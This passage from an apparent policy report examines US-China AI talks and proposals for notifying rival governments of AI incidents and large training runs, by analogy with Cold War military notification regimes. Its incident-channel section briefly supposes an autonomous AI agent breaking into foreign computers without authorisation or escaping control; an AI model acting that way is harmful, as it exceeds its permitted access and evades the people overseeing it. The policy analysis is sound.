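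Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention the incident channel or military AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement issued after the talks contains this understanding. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained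 how the understanding would work.

Trump made a broader announcement on 20 November, the day of Bessent's interview, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

The leaders' meeting was apparently not the exchange promised for November, because Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article dated 24 November, still described the dialogue as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the date as the 27th. No public account of the session or its results seems to have appeared by 28 November, so it is unclear whether the officials met.

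### A channel for incidents that nobody has defined

Neither government has published a list of the incidents that would call for a message. When the September agreement came out, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the fund manager Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash would count as an incident, and who on each side would answer.

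Before the Shenzhen meeting, specialists told VOA what might trigger a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's test would produce far more messages than Chan's. For example, the Hugging Face break-in would probably meet Triolo's test if the victim were abroad, but not Chan's unless it did serious damage.

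Governments have already solved much of this drafting problem for nuclear accidents. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government waited almost three days to announce it publicly, and did so only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Unlike the Final Act, the convention is a treaty. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's radiological safety. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, what happened, when and where. It must send more information as it becomes available, including the probable cause, the weather and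 the measures taken to protect people. Each state also names a contact point that can receive messages at any hour.

The AI channel could borrow most of the nuclear convention's terms. A government might have to warn another country when an AI system operating from its own territory had entered computers there without permission, or seemed likely to, and could do serious harm there. The warning would give the time, the systems affected, the probable cause and what the operator had done to stop it. This rule would leave much to judgement, as the nuclear convention does by setting no radiation level at which the duty to notify begins.

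Intent is harder to judge in an AI incident than in a nuclear accident. A state that received word of a radioactive cloud could assume it was an accident, because no one blows up their own reactor to harm a neighbour, but states do break into one another's computers on purpose. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that incidents could be either accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. A government will not send a warning about its own deliberate attack, and if the victim discovers the attack, the government may use the channel to blame it on an agent that escaped control. Such false claims would make genuine accidents a little harder to believe. To persuade the other side, the sender might have to hand over the agent's logs and instructions, which a company would be reluctant to share with a rival government.

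A state can also easily stay silent under the nuclear convention. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. In a 2019 paper in the journal PNAS, Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that its plant was responsible, and no other state has accepted responsibility either. The levels outside Russia were too low to harm anyone, so a state could argue that the convention did not apply. Europeans at least knew that something had happened, which the victim of a careful intrusion may not.

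Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism requires the two countries only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. He said agreed contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. This is a good argument for the channel, but it does not apply to training runs. Both countries lose if an escaped agent shuts down a hospital, whereas one country's successful training run may be what the other fears.

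### Why neither side has offered more

Beijing says it is serious about AI safety, but Lim and Kok report that it objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up with the United States. It also wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that position on 28 September in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) and promised to keep talking to Washington.

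Advance notice could make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up because of what it would reveal, even though it would not stop them from training anything. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A Chinese notice that gave the site of a run and the number of chips could show American officials which supply to cut off next. Information about training data would be just as awkward, because in September American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a charge that Beijing calls groundless. American companies run less of this risk, since they do not need China's permission to buy or rent chips.

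The Trump administration has different reasons for caution. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports. Bessent told CNBC that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. These are clearer objections to a limit or an agreed slowdown than to notice. But a government that relies on a lead has little desire to publish the timetable of its next models, and its companies have even less desire to do so.

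Observers in Washington do not expect much more soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely". Advance notice would require less than such a treaty, but more than either government has put in writing.

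### How rivals announce missile launches

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on 31 May 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down, and it stays valid for four days in case of delay. Unlike the 1975 rule, the agreement is legally binding and has no size threshold.

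The drafters also protected what each side most wanted to hide. Notice of a launch from a submarine need only name a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's position secret. Notice of a training run could similarly name a country or region instead of a data centre. That would help guard against sabotage and ease Beijing's worry about its chip supply, but the recipient would have less to check.

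The 1988 agreement on launch notices has lasted better than the limits on the weapons themselves. When Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, it promised to keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement. India and Pakistan have exchanged similar notices since 2005, despite several military crises.

The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, extended launch notification to many countries without making it law. More than 140 states have agreed to give notice of ballistic missile and space launches and to publish yearly declarations about their programmes. Its record has been more uneven. The United States sent no launch notices under the code for most of the first decade, and Russia suspended its notices in 2008. China has never joined, but it has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and it gave the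 United States some warning before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. China is therefore willing to announce a sensitive activity to a rival, at least when the rival would see it anyway and might misread it.

Launch notices suit the thing they announce. Training runs and model releases differ from it in several ways:

| | Missile launch | Training run | Public release of a model |
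|---|---|---|---|
| Is it brief? | Yes; an intercontinental flight takes about half an hour | No; days to months, sometimes with more post-training afterwards | It starts on a definite day, though often with a few selected customers |
| Can others count it? | Yes; one missile is one launch | Not easily; a developer can split a run or describe several as one | Mostly, though one model may come out in several versions |
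| Can the other side see it? | Yes; satellites detect the rocket's heat almost at once | They can see the data centre but not the run | Yes, once it is public, but not while only the developer is using it |

These differences affect how well anyone can check a notice. If Russia launches a missile without warning, American satellites record it within minutes and officials can compare it with the list of notices. A government could check notices of model releases almost as well by reading the news, but it could not draw up a comparable list of foreign training runs.

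Release is therefore much closer to a launch than training is. But notice of a release would solve a smaller problem than notice of a launch does. A missile test can look like the start of a nuclear attack, and the side watching has only minutes to decide how to respond. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a research rocket from Norway that resembled an American submarine missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch beforehand, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The release of a chatbot doesn't force anyone to decide within minutes whether they are under attack. A day's notice would spare a rival some surprise. If the notice described what the model could do, a few weeks might give the rival time to repair software that the model could help criminals break into. The developer might already have been using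 the model privately for months before giving notice.

The 1975 rule is a closer match for the training run itself, since a manoeuvre also lasted for days or weeks, varied in size and left neighbours unsure of its purpose. The launch agreements worked partly because their drafters chose an event that avoided the problems of duration and size. Any rule meant to give earlier warning about AI has to deal with those problems.

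## Promises without legal force, made by states for companies

The 1988 agreement on missile launches legally bound the United States and the Soviet Union, while the 1975 rule on manoeuvres was only a political promise. A president could make a similar promise about AI quickly and without asking a legislature, but could keep it only if private companies told the government what training runs they were planning.

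### What "politically binding" means

In the preamble to the military measures in the CSCE's *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), the signatories recognised that notice of major manoeuvres "rests upon a voluntary basis". In the clause just before, each had accepted responsibility for carrying out the measure. The two statements are consistent if "voluntary" means that no state had to sign, and "will", in the promise to notify, means that any state that did sign owed the others notice.

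NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1975), a confidential review four months after the summit, described notice of smaller manoeuvres as "encouraged, but not required". This implies that NATO governments thought the Final Act required notice of large ones.

The Final Act lists smaller manoeuvres and troop movements among the things that states "may" announce. No government needed permission to tell its neighbours about these, but listing them signalled that other states would welcome the news, without giving them grounds for complaint if it never came. The rule on observers uses both "will" and "voluntarily", which makes it stronger than an option but weaker than a firm commitment. A government could invite nobody to a particular exercise without breaking a promise, but it would have struggled to defend never inviting anyone.

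A treaty creates obligations under international law. If a state breaks a treaty, it owes the other parties a remedy. They may be able to suspend their own obligations in return, and they can go to court if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. The signatories of the Final Act ruled out these legal consequences by asking the Finnish government to send the text to the United Nations with a statement that it was not eligible for registration as a treaty. Under the UN Charter, a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice. Even so, NATO officials noticed that the Warsaw Pact governments were presenting the Act's principles on frontiers and sovereignty as virtually international law, though they reported no such claim about the notification of manoeuvres.

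The other extreme is a unilateral courtesy, which a government can drop without explaining itself. Switzerland had invited foreign observers to its manoeuvres in earlier years as a courtesy of this kind. It invited them again in 1975, and apparently now counted the invitation as fulfilling the Final Act too. The visitors saw much the same thing as before, but after Helsinki other states had a shared text to cite when they asked why a notice or an invitation had not come.

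### What a breach cost

No court could punish a state for failing to give notice, so any penalty had to come from other governments. They could make a simple public complaint that an exercise of more than 25,000 troops had gone ahead without notice. They could raise it again at the follow-up meeting scheduled for Belgrade in 1977, where each government would hear the others' opinion of its record. They could also stop announcing their own exercises.

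Retaliation was a weak threat. NATO countries went on announcing their manoeuvres, including some small ones, while the Warsaw Pact sent nothing. Retaliating would have hurt the NATO countries, because they wanted more openness in Europe and their own notices put them in a better position to complain. They also had critics at home to satisfy. In January 1976 a British member of parliament asked what the government was doing to implement the military provisions, and the minister Roy Hattersley replied that NATO had announced all its major exercises since the conference (Hansard, 1976).

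Soviet leaders valued the Final Act mainly for its principle that frontiers were inviolable, and Western governments insisted that all parts of the document had equal status. If the Soviet Union had openly ignored the notification rule, it would have given other states an excuse to disregard the principle on frontiers too.

A promise to announce training runs would bring no comparable benefit unless negotiators added one. The American and Chinese talks on AI are formally part of the two countries' trade talks, so negotiators might be able to tie the promise to trade benefits. This also creates a risk that either side could stop sending notices over a tariff dispute.

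### Why governments make such promises, and whether they keep them

The main advantage of promises without legal force is speed. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not enter into force until December 1990, partly because the US government doubted that it could verify Soviet compliance. The Final Act needed no ratification, and NATO countries were sending notices under it within months.

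Such promises are also easier to revise, at least in form. The signatories wrote in 1975 that experience could lead to "developing and enlarging" the measures. They agreed on stricter ones at Stockholm in September 1986, which took effect the following January, again without ratification. But reaching that agreement had taken eleven years. Leaving out legal force shortens the wait after an agreement but does little to speed up the negotiations. For AI, where a threshold based on computing power can become outdated in a year or two, the negotiating time matters more.

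The usual objection is that a promise that is easy to make is kept only by those who would have behaved well anyway. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in 1996 that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little beyond what the states already planned to do. If they are right, a good record of compliance is almost no evidence of whether the promise worked.

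At first, Soviet conduct seemed to support the objection. By early December 1975 no Warsaw Pact state had announced a manoeuvre. The major Soviet media dismissed NATO's notices as irrelevant and said that NATO's exercises were incompatible with the spirit of Helsinki. NATO officials nevertheless recorded no breach, because they knew of no Warsaw Pact manoeuvre in the area with more than 25,000 troops, although several smaller ones had taken place unannounced.

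The first notices arrived early in 1976. By late November the Warsaw Pact had announced three large manoeuvres, according to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1976). Two were Soviet exercises of about 25,000 men each. The rule applied only above 25,000, so Moscow could have tried to argue that it did not cover them. Soviet negotiators had also wanted the rule to require only five days' notice. The Soviet Union was therefore doing somewhat more than it would have chosen to, which is evidence against the strongest form of the objection that states promise only what they would do anyway.

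NATO officials thought the Warsaw Pact governments were trying to avoid criticism and build a record of compliance before the Belgrade meeting. They also suspected that these governments were somewhat embarrassed by the more generous Western practice. Moscow may also simply have needed time. A year earlier, the same officials had attributed the slow start partly to slow decision-making there. NATO's explanations are guesses about another alliance's motives, based on three manoeuvres.

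The promise led to almost nothing beyond the minimum it required. Hungary told foreign embassies about two small exercises, but too late and in too little detail for NATO to consider it meaningful. The Soviet Union invited observers only from a few nearby countries and accepted no Western invitation to send its own. On this evidence, the objection holds only for the optional measures, since Soviet officials mostly ignored the measures worded with "may" but carried out the one worded with "will".

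A similar promise for AI should therefore use "will" for the most important information and fix the date of a review meeting in advance. The dialogue between the United States and China could provide such a meeting. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already recommends using it to draw up joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. But embarrassment worked in 1976 partly because Western intelligence would probably have detected a missing notice, and it is much less likely to detect an undisclosed training run.

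### A government can announce only what it knows

The Soviet army and the foreign ministry that announced its manoeuvres belonged to the same government, so the leadership could order the army to tell the ministry about an exercise. A government that wants to announce a company's training run needs either a law that makes the company report it or the company's consent, and a political promise to a foreign state provides neither. An American president who made such a promise could not fine a company for failing to report a run unless a statute already allowed it. A political promise is quicker to make than a treaty because the legislature does not have to ratify it, but much of that speed is lost if the legislature then has to pass a law to make the promise work.

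The small number of developers makes it easier for states to make promises on their behalf. Belfield (2024) pointed out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The growth of post-training has made that estimate of frequency less reliable, but a regulator would still deal with only a handful of firms.

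The rules that governments have adopted so far give them information at very different times:

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Before training | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to general-purpose models since August 2025 | Sometimes, depending on when the company knows the run's size | Yes | Serious incidents |
| US federal reporting rule of 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Yes, for planned runs | Yes, including test results | – |
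| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Public report on the model; confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Became law in mid-2026 | No | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
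| China's measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | No | Filing and security assessment | Details of data and algorithms, if inspectors ask |
| White House accord | Voluntary, since September 2026 | Nothing goes to the government | Nothing goes to the government | Nothing goes to the government |

Among the rules in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the computing used to train a general-purpose model passes a set threshold, or after the company learns that it will, whichever comes first. According to the Act's preamble, companies allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends whether they will pass the threshold. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission went further and expected developers to estimate the total before they begin a large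 pre-training run.

The duty to notify the Commission can produce early notice but doesn't guarantee it. If a company settles the size of a run 60 days before the start, it must notify the Commission at least 46 days before it. If it settles the size only the day before, the deadline falls 13 days into the run, when a short run may already be over. The duty covers models for the European market, so a company that trains a model purely for its own use, or for customers elsewhere, may not have to notify the Commission. American developers that sell in Europe must still give the Commission information that no federal law requires them to give the US government.

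The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report on frontier models they were training or planned to train. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the government powers over industry. Until then, as Belfield noted, governments had learned about new models from public announcements or from companies that chose to tell them first. In September 2024 the department proposed that companies report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. Officials would then have heard about any run planned six months ahead at least three months before it started.

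President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the department had finalized its proposal. If Biden had promised other governments that the United States would announce large training runs, Trump could have cancelled the domestic measures needed to keep that promise in a single day. A promise that depends on an executive order can therefore fail without anyone formally withdrawing it.

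The existing American laws come from individual states. California requires developers to publish a report on a frontier model before deploying it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The largest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The default schedule is every three months, according to the text quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. These summaries may alert officials to a model before the public hears of it, but only once the company has a model it can use. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators first meant to make the assessments public, then decided to keep them confidential.

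California also has difficulty knowing whether the reports are complete. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law gives the state no systematic way to check, which leaves it dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois requires independent audits, while California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws otherwise impose nearly identical duties, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An audit a year later could reveal that a company had hidden something, but it would not help get a notice sent on time.

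In China, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, the internet regulator expects this before launch. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how much there was and how the algorithm works. The rules don't cover research that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. The Chinese government can probably learn more than these rules require companies to disclose, since officials have other ways to question a company. China might therefore be able to start sending notices without a new law, while the United States would need either a statute or the companies' cooperation.

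US federal law may change. *United States*, Tam's review of American rules from late November 2026, explains that federal measures are still largely voluntary and that bills with mandatory duties have not passed. The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which one of its two sponsors is now reworking. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under these proposals, the government would learn more about how companies build models and what goes wrong, but as described so far, they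 do not focus on telling it when a large training run will begin.

The White House has resisted even some requirements to report incidents after they happen. In February 2026 it opposed a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Officials called the bill "unfixable" in a letter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the state senate.

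### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Like the Final Act, it is a public promise by leaders that has no legal force.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is also to assess it. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive all their reports and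 make sure any problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor, and the companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves.

While a model is still in training, a company that keeps this promise will collect much of what a foreign government would want to know about the model, then send that information to its own board. Basu (2026) summed up the companies' part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

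The accord also lacks most of the pressures that discouraged breaches of the Final Act. Soviet officials who ignored the 1975 rule would have faced 34 other governments at Belgrade, many of them eager to complain. A company that neglects its controls under the accord answers to its own directors and to a president who wants the industry to move fast. Competitors might complain, but they have reason to avoid drawing attention to their own controls.

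Still, the accord shows that the administration can get most of the important American developers to agree to one text. It could also ask them to promise to tell the Commerce Department some weeks before they begin their largest runs. This would be quicker to arrange than a statute, and the signatories accepted in the accord that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. But notices to a rival state would then depend on two political promises that could each lapse, one between governments and one between the American government and its companies.

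### From the company to the rival government

Suppose the United States has promised China 21 days' notice of large training runs, and an American company has just set the starting date of one. The notice has to pass through a regulator, security officials and the State Department before it reaches Beijing. The table gives invented but plausible delays for three procedures. The first uses the EU's two-week deadline. The second assumes that California's three-month reporting cycle also covered planned runs, in which case a company would wait about 45 days on average for the next report.

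| Step | Two-week deadline | Quarterly reports | Fast procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company tells the regulator | 14 days | 45 days | 2 days |
| The regulator checks the report and asks questions | 10 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| Security officials and the company agree on what to leave out | 10 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| The State Department sends the notice | 3 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| Total delay | 37 days | 68 days | 5 days |
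| How far ahead the company must settle the date to allow 21 days' notice | 58 days | 89 days | 26 days |

If the company sets the start date 60 days ahead, the two-week deadline leaves 23 days' notice, just enough to keep the promise. With quarterly reports, the notice would reach Beijing 8 days after the run had started, or at worst more than seven weeks after, if the company had just missed a reporting date. If the company sets the date only 30 days ahead, the notice would arrive 7 days after the start even with the two-week deadline. By then, a cluster of half a million chips running at the speed assumed earlier would have finished a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

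Giving 21 days' notice is feasible for a large pre-training run, which developers plan months ahead, but only if the domestic deadline is short. It would often be impossible for post-training, because a developer may decide on another round of reinforcement learning a few days before it starts. For manoeuvres arranged at short notice, the Final Act asked states to notify at the earliest opportunity, and most post-training could easily fall under a similar exception.

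Most of the time that could be saved is in the middle of the chain, where officials and companies would spend weeks arguing about trade secrets and security if they had to decide for each run what to tell Beijing. They could instead agree once on a short form, as the drafters of 1975 did for manoeuvres, and fill it in for each run. The company could send it to the regulator and the State Department at the same time. A domestic law could also require the company to report 60 days before training begins, instead of two weeks after settling its plans.

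Existing American law would lengthen the chain of notification, because companies report to state agencies such as California's Office of Emergency Services. That office does not conduct foreign policy, so the federal government would have to arrange to get the information from it. The government receiving the notice would then have to pass it to the people who watch for foreign training runs. In 1995, a Norwegian rocket caused alarm in Russia because a notice sent in good time never reached the radar crews.

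A company might report late, understate a run or decide that the rule does not cover it. The American government would then unknowingly send a false notice or none at all. If Beijing later discovered the run, it could not easily tell whether Washington had lied or had been misled, and Washington might need weeks to find out what had happened. American officials could truthfully say that they had not known about the run, but Chinese officials would have little reason to believe them. The Soviet government could hardly have made the same claim about 40,000 of its own soldiers on an unannounced exercise.

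## Deciding which training runs count

A company or government can also avoid disclosing a training run without breaking any promise if the rule does not cover the run. Under the 1975 Final Act, notice was due only for manoeuvres that involved more than 25,000 troops and took place inside a defined area. A state that did not want to give notice could call the activity something else, use fewer troops or hold it elsewhere. Developers could do much the same with training runs, and renaming would be the hardest of these methods to prevent.

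### When an exercise becomes a "movement"

The Final Act made notice of troop movements optional. Soon after the signing, US State and Defense Department advisers looked for a way to avoid telling the Soviet Union about Reforger, the regular airlift of American soldiers to exercises in West Germany. According to declassified cables described on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive in Washington, they believed that the Act would not require notice if they described Reforger as "a military movement".

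The argument had some merit. Flying troops across the Atlantic is a movement in the ordinary sense, and NATO's 1979 study says the allies had made sure their CSCE proposals would not hinder plans to reinforce Europe. But the soldiers were flying in to take part in an exercise, and a Soviet analyst watching them arrive would have cared little what Washington called the flights.

The United States probably did not use the argument to keep the whole operation secret. By February 1979 the NATO allies had announced all thirteen of their manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, and some of the notices mentioned related troop movements. This record suggests that Washington announced the field exercises and treated the airlift, at most, as a detail of them. It does not show how Washington handled Reforger in any particular year. The Unredacted article suggests that the United States gave no notice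 in 1983, when 170 flights carried 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. But the article was written without access to the cables for that year, and NATO's earlier practice suggests that the United States did give notice.

The 1983 figures also show that the need for a notice can depend on where one activity ends and the next begins. The airlift alone was too small to need a notice, whatever it was called, but the airlift and the manoeuvres that followed were part of an operation of about 40,000 troops.

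Russia later found a more effective label, the surprise inspection. The Vienna Document normally requires 42 days' notice of a large exercise, but it waives this requirement when commanders call out their troops without warning, since an army can't test its readiness with a drill announced six weeks ahead. The European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025) reports that Russia used surprise inspections to escape the rules. In the summers before its big September exercises, it often moved units towards the exercise areas under cover of these inspections. Any AI rule that excuses post-training because developers arrange it at short notice would invite the same abuse.

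### Training under other names

Developers have more labels to choose from than armies do, and can, for instance, call a training run an experiment. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, not into the final training runs of the models it released. A rule that covered only final runs would miss most of this computing, and a company could keep calling a large run an experiment until it turned out well.

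Frequent updates are another difficulty. In 2025, the coding-tool company Cursor described how it updated one of its models several times a day, using data on which suggestions its users accepted. This kind of training has no start date to announce three weeks ahead. Internal deployment can work the same way on a larger scale. When engineers use a new model in their daily work, they produce a record of which of its attempts succeeded, which the company can use in the next round of training.

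Even within reinforcement learning, developers could disagree about what counts as training. Much of the computing goes into producing attempts at a task, and only part into adjusting the model's parameters afterwards. Suppose a round takes 10²⁶ FLOP, with four-fifths spent on the attempts. A developer who counts the attempts as use of the model rather than training could report 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, adds little to a count of operations. By the rule of thumb for pre-training, training a model with 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by a larger model takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹², or 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the larger model has a trillion active parameters, writing the tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP more, which brings the total to less than a quarter of 10²⁵. DeepSeek used this method in January 2025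 to train several small models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples that it had produced with the help of R1.

### Four possible starting points

A rule could avoid some of these arguments by tying notification to a single event in a model's life cycle, but the earliest events tend to reveal the least, and the clearest one comes last.

| Event that makes notice due | How early it comes | How clear it is | What it misses |
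|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pre-training | Usually several months before release | Fairly clear: a large planned job that begins from random parameters | New models built from old ones |
| Start of a large reinforcement-learning run | Weeks or months before release | Unclear: rounds stop, resume and change size | A series of small rounds |
| First internal use | Sometimes months before release, but after the model has its abilities | Unclear: staff try out unfinished versions during training | Use that the company describes as testing |
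| Public release | Last | Very clear | Models that the company keeps for itself |

Public release is the easiest event to define and check, but notice of it would often come very late. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If OpenAI had given other governments 21 days' notice of the release, they would have heard about the model roughly six months after training ended.

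Pre-training is the best main trigger for notification. Notice is most useful for correcting a rival's beliefs about the size, timing and sponsor of a run, and the developer knows all three before pre-training begins. The developer also knows when it is starting from random parameters, which leaves little room for honest disagreement about whether pre-training has happened.

However, pre-training is becoming a smaller part of the work. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A company could also keep improving one old pre-trained model for years and never have anything to announce. The rule would therefore need a second trigger. Internal use is more practical than reinforcement learning because a company has to give its staff access to a model, which leaves a dated record. Notice might be due, for example, when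 more than 100 employees are allowed to use the model for ordinary work, or when it is allowed to act on the company's own computers without a person approving each step. A company could hold the number at 99 for a while, but it would lose much of the benefit of the model.

Governments would probably resist this second notice more strongly, because it would reveal to rivals that a new capability was already in use. Negotiators might be tempted to make it optional, but the record of the 1970s suggests that governments would then give very few such notices.

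### What happened below 25,000 troops

A Soviet division at full strength had roughly 12,000 men, so two could exercise together without reaching the notification threshold, and other pairs could do the same elsewhere at the same time. As far as NATO governments knew, the Warsaw Pact's unannounced manoeuvres in the autumn of 1975 all stayed below the threshold.

Western newspapers accused the Warsaw Pact of shrinking its exercises to stay below the notification threshold. The US State Department's *Background Paper on Soviet CBM Policy* (1977) found no evidence for the charge. A threshold exempts medium-sized exercises that armies hold for ordinary reasons, as well as any that a government has deliberately shrunk.

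States could also choose to give notice of smaller manoeuvres with amphibious or airborne troops, but this did not fill the gap. According to NATO's study, the Yugoslav delegation at the Belgrade meeting expressed regret that states had failed to announce amphibious manoeuvres.

The exemption for smaller activity mattered most during the Polish crisis. The trade union Solidarity had emerged in Poland in the summer of 1980, and neighbouring governments wanted it suppressed. In June 1981 NATO reviewed the seven months to the start of May and reported that the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had carried out extensive military preparations and manoeuvres in and around Poland to influence events there. It also concluded that the available evidence did not show that the Soviet activity required notice under the Final Act. Nobody had announced a manoeuvre during those months, and NATO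 had no sign that a major one had taken place in Eastern Europe.

NATO officials had no grounds for complaint under the notification rule, but they wrote that the pressure on Poland could count as an implicit violation of the Final Act's principles against threatening force and interfering in other states' affairs. Because no notice was due, the lack of one also gave the Poles no warning. The Soviet Union did announce Zapad-81, the far larger exercise it held that September.

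### Zapad 2017

Stockholm in 1986 and later agreements lowered the thresholds, but governments went on arguing about which troops to count. Under the Vienna Document, states must announce an exercise of 9,000 troops or more, and at 13,000 they must also invite observers. In September 2017 Russia and its ally Belarus held an exercise called Zapad ("West"), and declared about 12,700 troops. They had therefore given notice, but the declared figure was 300 short of the level at which other states would have had a right to send observers. (Belarus invited some anyway.)

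Several Western governments did not believe Russia's figure of 12,700 troops. Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, said before the exercise that more than 100,000 would take part. Later estimates by Western analysts mostly fell between these figures, and varied with how many other Russian drills from about the same time they included. Russia could defend its figure as the size of the exercise it had named, but its critics were estimating the size of everything that seemed to belong to the same plan.

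The wording of the Vienna Document made this dispute hard to settle. As the European Leadership Network explains, the thresholds apply to land forces under a "single operational command". A government can therefore put parts of a large exercise under different commanders and count each part separately, as Russia has done. Although the phrase looks more exact than anything in the Final Act, the Russian general staff mostly used it as a guide to structuring exercises on paper.

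Zapad 2025 shows how much an exercise's size can depend on how it is counted, even without deception. Lithuanian intelligence expected up to 30,000 troops, including only 8,000 in Belarus. The full 30,000 would be more than twice the threshold for inviting observers, but the Belarusian part alone would be too small to require notice. Belarus gave notice and invited observers anyway. Russia had by then stopped applying the Vienna Document.

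### The same problem in FLOP

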